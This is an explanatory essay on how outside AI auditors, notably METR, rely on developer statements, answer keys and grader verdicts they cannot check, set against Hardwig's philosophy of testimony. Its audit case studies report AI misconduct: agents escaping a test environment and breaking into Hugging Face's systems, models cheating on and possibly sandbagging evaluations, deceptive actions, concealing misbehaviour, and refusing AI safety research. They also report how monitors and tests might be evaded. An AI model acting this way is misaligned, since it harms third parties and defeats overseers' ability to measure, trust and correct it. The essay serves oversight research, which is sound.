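# How third-party AI auditors rely on evidence and classifications they cannot check

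## What does an outside auditor examine, and what must it take from others?

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that developed it, by people outside that company. It is meant to give customers, insurers, regulators and the public a conclusion they can use about a system they cannot inspect themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for such audits at the companies with the most capable systems, and divides the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures what a system does or how a company operates, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

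Auditors do only part of this work themselves. Suppose an auditor concludes that a chatbot gives no serious help to someone who wants to make a poison gas. That conclusion relies on tests that the developer's staff ran, questions that chemists wrote before the chatbot existed, and the work of graders who sorted its replies into harmful and harmless. Different people produce, classify and interpret the evidence, which we can call a division of evidential labour. An input is anything the conclusion draws on. It is unchecked if the auditor has not itself established that the input is true, and load-bearing if the conclusion would change were the input false.

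### Auditors, internal testers and readers of documents

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows a convention of sorting audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, examines a supplier, usually to check that the supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific job of auditing, normally against standards set in advance.

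These categories are less clear when the developer pays the auditor. Some people would call a consultant hired by the developer a third party, as Raji and colleagues note, while others would deny that the work is external at all. The dispute has also arisen in California, where the governor signed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, a sponsor of the legislation, warned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. In the broad sense, an auditor is any person or body outside the developer that assesses an AI system or the developer's claims about it, including paid evaluators, government institutes and reviewers of documents.

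A developer's own testers can examine the whole system and question the people who built it, but they are not independent of the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product ships on time.

A developer may also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to release, and an outsider may review it without testing the system. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a holistic review. The reviewer traces the argument from test results to conclusion and looks for circular steps, unstated assumptions and places where the developer treats a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. This can show that a conclusion does not follow from the results, but wrong results are much harder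 to spot on paper, and the Forum acknowledges that documents describe the intended design rather than the system as it runs. An auditor can check the results more directly by repeating the developer's tests or running its own. According to the Forum, repeating tests often reveals errors in the original testing or shows that the model responds quite differently to a slightly different prompt.

### What the developer lets the auditor see

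*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes audits by what the developer lets the auditor inspect. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) and its activations (the values computed as it processes an input), and can fine-tune it, or train it further. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's methods, source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

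An auditor with only black-box access cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. With white-box access, it can study the model without the filter and fine-tune the model to check for dormant dangerous abilities. Outside-the-box access, such as access to internal test reports, helps the auditor choose what to test by showing where the developer found problems. But much of this information is evidence produced by others, which the auditor must take on trust.

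According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Access has since widened in some arrangements. In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations to work inside the company as embedded assessors. OpenAI's list of what they may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, saved versions of models, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on the needs of each assessment.

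### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much a reader must still assume to believe the conclusion. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and their cost and date estimates for these levels are loose.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor queries several versions of it through an API (a programming interface for sending inputs and reading outputs), interviews key staff, and takes the developer's formal statements largely at face value. If the developer misdescribed how it trained the model, claimed to follow a procedure that its staff ignore, or failed to mention a second, more dangerous model, the auditor would probably not notice. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such an audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Among the first audits of this kind, they include a review of a developer's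 report on sabotage risk by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

An audit at AAL-2, moderate assurance, lasts months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's internal tests, reads decision records, and confirms that the model being tested is the one in use. A developer that reports only its favourable results runs a real risk of being caught. The developer could still misstate whatever lies outside the sample, or hide an entire training run, because the auditor assumes that the sampled areas represent the rest and that nobody is deceiving it.

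At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to every model, can examine any decision, and monitor the developer over several years. They also reconcile the developer's computing power with its declared uses, which makes a large undeclared training run hard to conceal. To mislead them, the developer would have to corrupt the monitoring equipment, collude with others or exploit tampered hardware. At AAL-4, several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and the hardware produces signed records of its own state. A developer could then cheat only by using an evasion technique that the scheme's designers had not anticipated or an unknown flaw in the cryptography. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable systems generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

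The levels mainly describe protection against a developer's mistakes and deceptions. They offer less protection against errors by people unconnected to the developer. If a chemist marked a wrong answer as correct in a test set, an auditor with signed hardware records could prove how the score was produced, but the score would still be unreliable.

### Five kinds of input

It therefore helps to sort inputs by who made them. An answer key is the set of correct answers or automatic tests that a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) uses to score a system. A grader is a person or model that sorts a system's outputs into categories.

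| Input | Who produces it | Has that person examined the system? | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer test results | The developer's evaluation staff | Yes, though perhaps an earlier version | Repeat a sample with the same prompts and scoring rules; read the logs |
| Developer statements | Managers and engineers, sometimes in a signed letter | Some have; others pass on what colleagues told them | Compare with records and interviews; a claim that something does not exist is hardest to test |
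| Answer keys | Benchmark authors and the specialists they recruit | Usually not; the key may be older than the system | Ask a second specialist to answer a sample afresh |
| Graders' verdicts | Human raters or a grading model | They see outputs only | Grade a sample again without seeing the first verdicts |
| Category of the system | The developer under its own safety policy, or a legislator or regulator | The developer has; a legislator has not | Compare the system's uses and test results with the criteria for the category |

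The people who know the system best work for its developer, which has the most to gain from a good result. Benchmark authors often have no stake in the result, but most have never seen the system. Even public bodies with legal powers commonly defer to the developer. According to Raji and colleagues, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI.

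A model's risk category is easy to overlook because the developer often assigns it before the audit begins. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirming selected results may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while a model close to the threshold may also deserve tests by independent methods. An auditor that accepts the developer's placement of the model therefore lets the developer influence how thoroughly the model is tested.

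### No access, no expertise, no time

An auditor may leave an input unchecked for different reasons, each with its own remedy: it cannot get the evidence, it lacks the expertise to judge the evidence, or its contract ends before it can do the check.

An auditor that lacks access can get it only from the developer or through a law that binds the developer. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors in OpenAI's arrangement can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to more staff. Developers have legitimate secrets to protect, so Brundage and colleagues recommend secure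 rooms and monitored devices that let auditors read material they may not take away.

An auditor that lacks expertise can often hire a specialist or subcontract part of the work, but some fields have few specialists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside bodies that tested one developer's models before release, and the descriptions of only two mention chemical capabilities. Both are government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Where the relevant knowledge is classified, paying for expertise is not enough, because the auditor also needs to be given access.

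A longer contract, an earlier start or a larger team would fix a lack of time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing dates that developers and testers have published. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. METR did most of its reported work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week.

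One recent inquiry suffered from all of these shortages. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and that they could not query the main model involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly below those of human researchers. The short schedule had thus led them to rely on another unchecked input. One of the researchers also admitted to lacking good methods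 for understanding what many agents do together. More days would have helped with the reading, but the researchers still could not have queried the model.

An auditor with limited access to a model can sometimes compensate with more queries or a larger auditing model. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the size of each auditor, how many queries it could make and how far it could see into the model under audit. When the task was to measure whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. When the task was to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another, success depended on deeper access. Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a large commercial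 model. The second result is still evidence against replacing access with more testing when the developer may be dishonest.

### An imaginary audit

A developer might ask an outside auditor whether a new chatbot could substantially help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. The auditor might have three weeks, API access and no chemist on staff.

The question already relies on other people's judgement. Its wording comes from the developer's safety policy, which defines how much help is "substantial" and what an untrained person is presumed to know. The developer has also classified the chatbot as below the policy's danger threshold, so the contract allows three weeks for the audit rather than three months.

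The developer then supplies two versions of the model, the one it plans to release and one without the safeguards that make the chatbot refuse dangerous requests. The auditor needs the second version because refusals would hide what the model can do. It has only the developer's word that the first version is the one customers will get and that the second is just as capable.

The auditor uses questions that outside chemists wrote. It relies on their judgement about which steps would stop an amateur and which answers are correct. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may merely reflect general microbiology, and a chemistry test may likewise reflect only general chemistry. The auditor cannot determine whether it does without a chemist's help.

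The auditor runs the questions itself. It writes the prompts, rephrases the ones that fail and keeps the logs, but three weeks of testing may miss an ability that appears only under very skilful prompting. The chatbot returns several thousand long replies, more than the team can read, so a second language model uses the chemists' scoring guide to label each one "useful to an attacker" or "not useful". A chemist hired for the day reads fifty of the replies, and the auditor counts the labels.

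The auditor examines the safeguards last. The developer reports that a filter on the public version blocks requests about chemical weapons, and that its staff rarely got past it. The auditor spends two days trying to get past the filter with its own attacks and fails. It relies on the developer's report for anything it didn't test, and on a promise that the filter will keep the same settings after release.

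The auditor writes that in three weeks of testing through an API it found no evidence that the chatbot could substantially help an untrained person to make a chemical weapon. Apart from running the questions and the two days of attacks, every step towards that finding depended on someone else's judgement, but an error in some of those inputs would matter more than an error in others. If the stripped version really lacks the knowledge, the conclusion stands even if the developer's report on its filter is entirely false. If the stripped version scored badly only because the grading model mistook useful replies for useless ones, the conclusion loses its main support, however honest the developer has been, and the filter matters much more. Since the importance of each input depends on the other evidence, the auditor cannot finish its list of critical inputs before the results are in.

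## What have auditors of frontier models accepted on the developer's word?

METR has published a series of assessments of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In them, it records much of what the developers told it and how far it could check those claims. Some assessments evaluate a model, and others review a developer's own safety argument. The developer's word matters in both, but at different points.

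### GPT-5 and the first assurance checklist

METR spent three weeks evaluating the reasoning version of GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to survive and copy itself outside human control. METR expected these conclusions to hold after one more improvement about as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5.

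METR mainly measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR estimated this at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR also ran an automated monitor over the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, in 789 test runs. The monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

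A low score shows limited ability only if the model was trying. The model's written reasoning can help show whether it was, but only if training had not taught it to leave things out. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results, but thought this would take an unlikely leap in ability. Its reasons for ruling out such a leap included OpenAI's answers to a new assurance checklist, which asks a developer to confirm or deny METR's assumptions in writing. In its summary of those answers, OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that METR's measurements fitted the growth in computing power used for training, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results and no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

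METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits these answers with raising METR's confidence that the measurements and the monitoring were not misleading. Most of the answers concern training and internal results, which an evaluator cannot check by prompting the model. So although METR measured the time horizon itself, it relied partly on OpenAI when it treated that figure as a fair guide to the most the model could do.

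Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined the same model but depended on OpenAI in a different way. OpenAI gave it rate-limited access to the model's internal reasoning, and Apollo used a grader based on o3 to estimate how often the model reasoned about being tested. Across 26 evaluations, Apollo found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. Apollo had designed its scenarios to provoke deception, so the 4% does not estimate how often the model deceives ordinary users. The system card's figure for ordinary use comes from OpenAI's own monitor, which flagged about 2.1% of responses in a representative set of conversations. Apollo also warned that the model's frequent reasoning about evaluations made it harder to tell whether the model was honest or only behaving well for the test.

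### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

In its next assessment, METR began with the developer's argument instead of a test. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, and had called this risk very low but not negligible. The report covered nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic also made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

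METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. The only measurements of its own that METR used were time horizons it had estimated earlier for other purposes. METR briefly considered testing Anthropic's monitors on recorded model misbehaviour, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers it decided that the recorded behaviour was too different from what the monitors were meant to detect.

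The rest of the evidence came from Anthropic. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model. METR could fully check the editing of the public report. It compared the public text with the original, confirmed that Anthropic had marked its cuts, and judged that the cuts were justified on balance.

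Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist with ten assumptions. They fall into four subjects.

| Subject | What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What a direct check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or suppressed ability | No training had silently reduced abilities relevant to Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy and AI research; METR knew of any surprising feature that substantially changed what the model could do; the model had no known abilities that only undisclosed tools or settings would bring out | Training records, and further training of the model to bring out hidden abilities |
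| The model's reasoning | The model did not perform especially large amounts of computation between visible pieces of text; there was no known reason for its written reasoning to look misleadingly clear or innocent; METR's access showed the raw reasoning and not a summary | The model's design, the rules for reward in training, and the original output for comparison |
| Misleading test results | Nobody had observed the model sandbagging at any point in training, despite monitoring that should have detected it; there was no known reason for its results to mislead more than such results usually do | Logs of the training and of the monitoring |
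| METR's access and information | METR had everything that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities; its access and information were good enough to match the best performance seen internally | A free search of internal documents, and Anthropic's best internal results |

Several of these assumptions are about what Anthropic knew. A company can truthfully confirm that it has not observed sandbagging even if the model has been sandbagging unnoticed, so the value of the answer depends on how well the company looked. METR dealt with this in the sandbagging item by also asking Anthropic to confirm that suitable monitoring had been running. The "no known reason" items don't include a similar request.

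Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. So readers can see which questions METR thought important, but not whether any answer was worrying.

### Follow-up questions and one interview

After reading the answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail in five areas. Anthropic supplied evidence on two of them: how accurate its monitors were, and what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. Going by METR's account, this reply is slightly narrower than the question.

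The fourth request concerned effective compute, an estimate of how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate therefore counts better methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic used the estimated increase to help rule out a dramatic difference in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the increase was modest, experience with the earlier model was a reasonable guide to the later one. Anthropic first gave METR a little information about its method. It later explained how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms, and said whether Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark matched projections from early in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

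METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates, and it agreed that Anthropic should keep them out of the public report. It said the estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redacted material that affected its assessment. The argument did not depend on the estimates alone, because METR's time horizons were a separate check on how capable the models were. But anyone outside the two organisations has to trust Anthropic's calculation and METR's judgement that it was plausible.

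METR tried to test Anthropic's checklist answers against independent accounts, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and the written answers.

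One interview is a weak check on ten assumptions that range from the model's design to its treatment in training. The employee may also have learned some of the facts from the colleagues who wrote the answers. METR had separately asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to its employees, which would let anyone who spotted a false answer object. That is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the interviews less useful, because fewer employees can then give an account without having seen the answers.

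### The answer that changed

METR's remaining request was about training pressure on the chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down without losing them, and its written reasoning becomes weaker evidence about its goals. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it may not have been. Anthropic then revised parts of its report and later published information on the subject in the documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

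Anthropic's first answer looks more like an honest error than deceit. Nothing in METR's account suggests that METR could have disproved it from outside, so a company intent on deception could have repeated it. Anthropic instead reported the training pressure, which weakened its own argument. METR cited that pressure in a significant objection to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning, and only "mostly" agreed with the claim.

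The correction is weaker evidence about Anthropic's other answers. METR was asking to interview staff, and even a dishonest company might correct an answer that its employees could contradict while leaving other false answers uncorrected. One correction also doesn't give an error rate for the checklist, because METR chose its follow-up questions for their importance to the argument, not at random, and has not published whether the other answers proved accurate.

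Anthropic was honest, but it had given METR a written answer before doing the work needed to support it. METR could not have seen this from the answer itself. The mistake came to light because METR asked how Anthropic knew. Asking that exposes such a mistake only if the developer is willing to check. Otherwise, an auditor would need training records or a witness whom the developer does not control.

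The mistake did not change METR's conclusion, so that conclusion did not depend on the first answer. METR still thought serious hidden misalignment was unlikely, given experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Both reasons depend partly on the view that progress was gradual, which the effective-compute estimates supported. When one input from Anthropic lost some of its value, METR relied more on others, including one it could not verify.

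### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: assurances assumed to be true

In November 2025, METR spent about two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly above GPT-5's and in line with the existing trend. It also used an automated monitor and human readers to search a limited sample of 81 transcripts, and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging.

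METR again published a summary of OpenAI's assurances, this time stating plainly that it had not independently verified them and was assuming they were true. One assurance had changed. In August, OpenAI had said it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve GPT-5's performance. Now it said it had shared any such technique with METR, so METR depended on the disclosure being complete. Another line still refers to GPT-5's reasoning where a reader would expect the new model's, perhaps because of a copying error.

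METR had little time to question OpenAI's answers. It sent the checklist on 5 November and received replies to the most critical parts on 10 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model under test, and METR collected most of its published results after that warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

METR's conclusion covered the next six months. From past growth, METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it adopted 20 hours as a cautious ceiling. The projection assumed no breakthrough in algorithms and no exceptionally large increase in computing power. OpenAI supplied information about METR's assumptions that readers cannot examine because it is confidential. METR said that, given this information, the 20-hour ceiling was justified.

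### Claude Opus 4.6: private answers and weeks of public use

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR wrote two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, one on the draft of 11 February 2026 and one on a revised draft of 3 March. METR recommends the version on the February draft because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

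METR had more evidence of its own this time, including a time-horizon estimate, preliminary results from unreleased tests, and counts of how often the model cheated. It found 19 cheating runs while measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon and five for the model's predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it used different equipment and detection procedures for the two models.

METR also put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic, and some of the private answers led it to soften or drop objections. For example, Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them, but that people had done a basic check of the unscanned environments and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then reduced a significant objection to a minor one. In another case, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier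 models, whose refusals had been especially common in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. METR wanted to know why the behaviour had changed. It withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained in private, but its review does not say what the explanation was.

Anthropic's private answers to METR could also weaken its case. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR thought the differences were too large for strong reassurance, based on its own tests and what Anthropic disclosed about changes in scale and training. Anthropic also admitted that one of its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at them. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

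When Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals. It remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise a test and behave differently.

METR accepted the overall conclusion in both versions, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. This evidence did not have to come from Anthropic, and many people outside the company could have noticed problems. But several of the routes to sabotage involve Anthropic's own research, where the public would see nothing. The evidence also arrives only after release, so it cannot inform the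 decision to release the model. METR had similarly noted of GPT-5 that some of the risks it assessed arise from internal use and theft, so the best time to act on them would already have passed when METR received access.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its wider risk report of February 2026, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6, given modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

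METR's March review said that five of the sixteen participants first gave answers suggesting that the model might meet this threshold, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. The second statement was wrong, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic disclosed this when METR examined the survey for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. Anthropic had judged that this person was clearly answering something different, and had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered that claim inaccurate and recorded it as a significant issue, because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had therefore repeated an unchecked statement in its own published work, and it learned of the error by asking the same developer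 further questions.

The questionnaire gave METR more information than the summary had. The lowest option for the main question was "unlikely", defined as any probability below 50%, so sixteen such answers could mean anything from no risk to a nearly 50% chance. The questionnaire's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model reached one of Anthropic's danger levels, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them strongly, but it received only summaries of those conversations.

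Anthropic's argument also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of the automation of other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked the relevant knowledge of fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It agreed in large part because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Among these assessments, this is the clearest case of an auditor reaching the developer's conclusion without relying on the developer's main evidence.

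### GPT-5.6 Sol: when the auditor's own measurement failed

In June 2026 the dependence ran the other way. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The time horizon then depended on how METR scored those runs:

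| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Whether to count cheating runs as successes had mattered little for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of that model's 385 runs, and counting them as successes raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes, which METR said would not have changed its conclusions.

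METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. It inferred from this that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR cited other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities as its grounds.

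The trend indicates what to expect of a new model, but not whether a particular model fits it. One use of an evaluation is to reveal a model that has jumped ahead of the trend, and METR's own measurement had become too uncertain to do this. Only one of the two grounds for the conclusion, OpenAI's scores, was then about GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and METR does not describe repeating the tests behind those scores. If the scores had been badly wrong, the conclusion would have lost most of its support.

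OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because a company that does so might also notice something worse. METR added that future models could appear better behaved only because they had become harder to catch, and that the usual tests before release could not settle this because they examine too little of a developer's internal systems.

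### The developer's right to review the findings

The developers in these assessments could influence what METR published as well as what it saw.

| Assessment | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's approval was necessary, and it could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone |
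| Opus 4.6 sabotage reviews, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive details or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training |
| Automated-research review, May 2026 | Anthropic had the same powers | Anthropic made no redactions |

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions. Even so, METR cautions readers not to treat its evaluations of OpenAI's models as robust formal oversight. Readers who see only published reviews cannot tell how a developer would have used its powers against a damaging one. In the 2026 reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed a missing review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

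METR obtained more editorial freedom in a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company provided its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them, and none had the right to approve the final report. But any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its information, and each could redact material concerning it. METR explicitly noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

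METR also said that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected how often it contested their redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main findings. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models and let it use them for free.

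## When is it reasonable to rely on evidence one cannot check?

METR published conclusions that relied on statements about training that it could not check. Whether anyone can be justified in believing something on that basis is a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and its grounds. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything we learn from another person's word, not just in court. Most of them have had patients, jurors and physicists in mind when discussing it.

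### A paper with 99 authors

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argues that if person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has good reasons to believe that A has done the inquiry needed to get it, then B can rationally believe the claim, even if B has no evidence for it and could never carry out the inquiry or understand its results. For example, Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, although he has no evidence for either and cannot follow the mathematics of relativity. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller part of what was known.

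B's reasons support the view that A knows what he is talking about, but they add nothing to the case for p. A chain of people relying on one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. With Anthropic's staff survey, readers relied on METR and METR relied on Anthropic, whose account was wrong.

Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles, which had 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Five groups in different places then examined more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. They were all experimentalists, so none could do the theoretical work that gave the experiment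 much of its point. Neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

Hardwig describes a chain of five people, some of whom rely on what others know, and the imaginary chemistry audit can be described in the same way. A chemist knows which answers to the test questions are correct. An engineer knows that the tested model is as capable as the one the developer will release. A marker relies on the chemist's answers and finds that the model scored badly. The auditor relies on the engineer and the marker, and infers that the released model cannot give serious help. A regulator relies on the auditor. Nobody has all the evidence for the conclusion. According to Hardwig, we must say either that the auditor and the regulator know it "vicariously", without having the evidence, or that only the group knows it, so that each member may say "we know" but not "I know". The second option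 is a problem for a regulator who wants a judgement independent of the developer, because the group includes the developer's engineer.

In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that trust is often more basic than data or argument, because researchers who refuse to trust their colleagues cannot have the best evidence. A physicist who accepted only her own measurements would have no estimate of the particles' lifetime. Trusting others can therefore be a better basis for belief than checking for oneself. Similarly, an auditor with no chemist on staff would probably make a chemistry answer key worse by correcting it. Hardwig added that a speaker's reliability depends on character as well as competence, including how well the speaker judges the limits of their own knowledge. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was honest, but the company misjudged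 the limits of what it knew.

The physicists differ from an AI developer in ways that weaken the comparison. Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years, so an error in the 1983 result had a fair chance of being found, but no rival laboratory can repeat a developer's private training run. Hardwig also says a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or will not admit a mistake for fear of losing authority. He says such motives matter less among peers, because peers can test an argument on its merits and will detect a colleague's bias.

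How much the developer's motives matter depends on the auditor's access. The developer's reasons for reporting a result hardly matter if the auditor can rerun the test, but if it can only read the result, those reasons are a large part of what it can judge the result by.

### What a community gains by dividing the work

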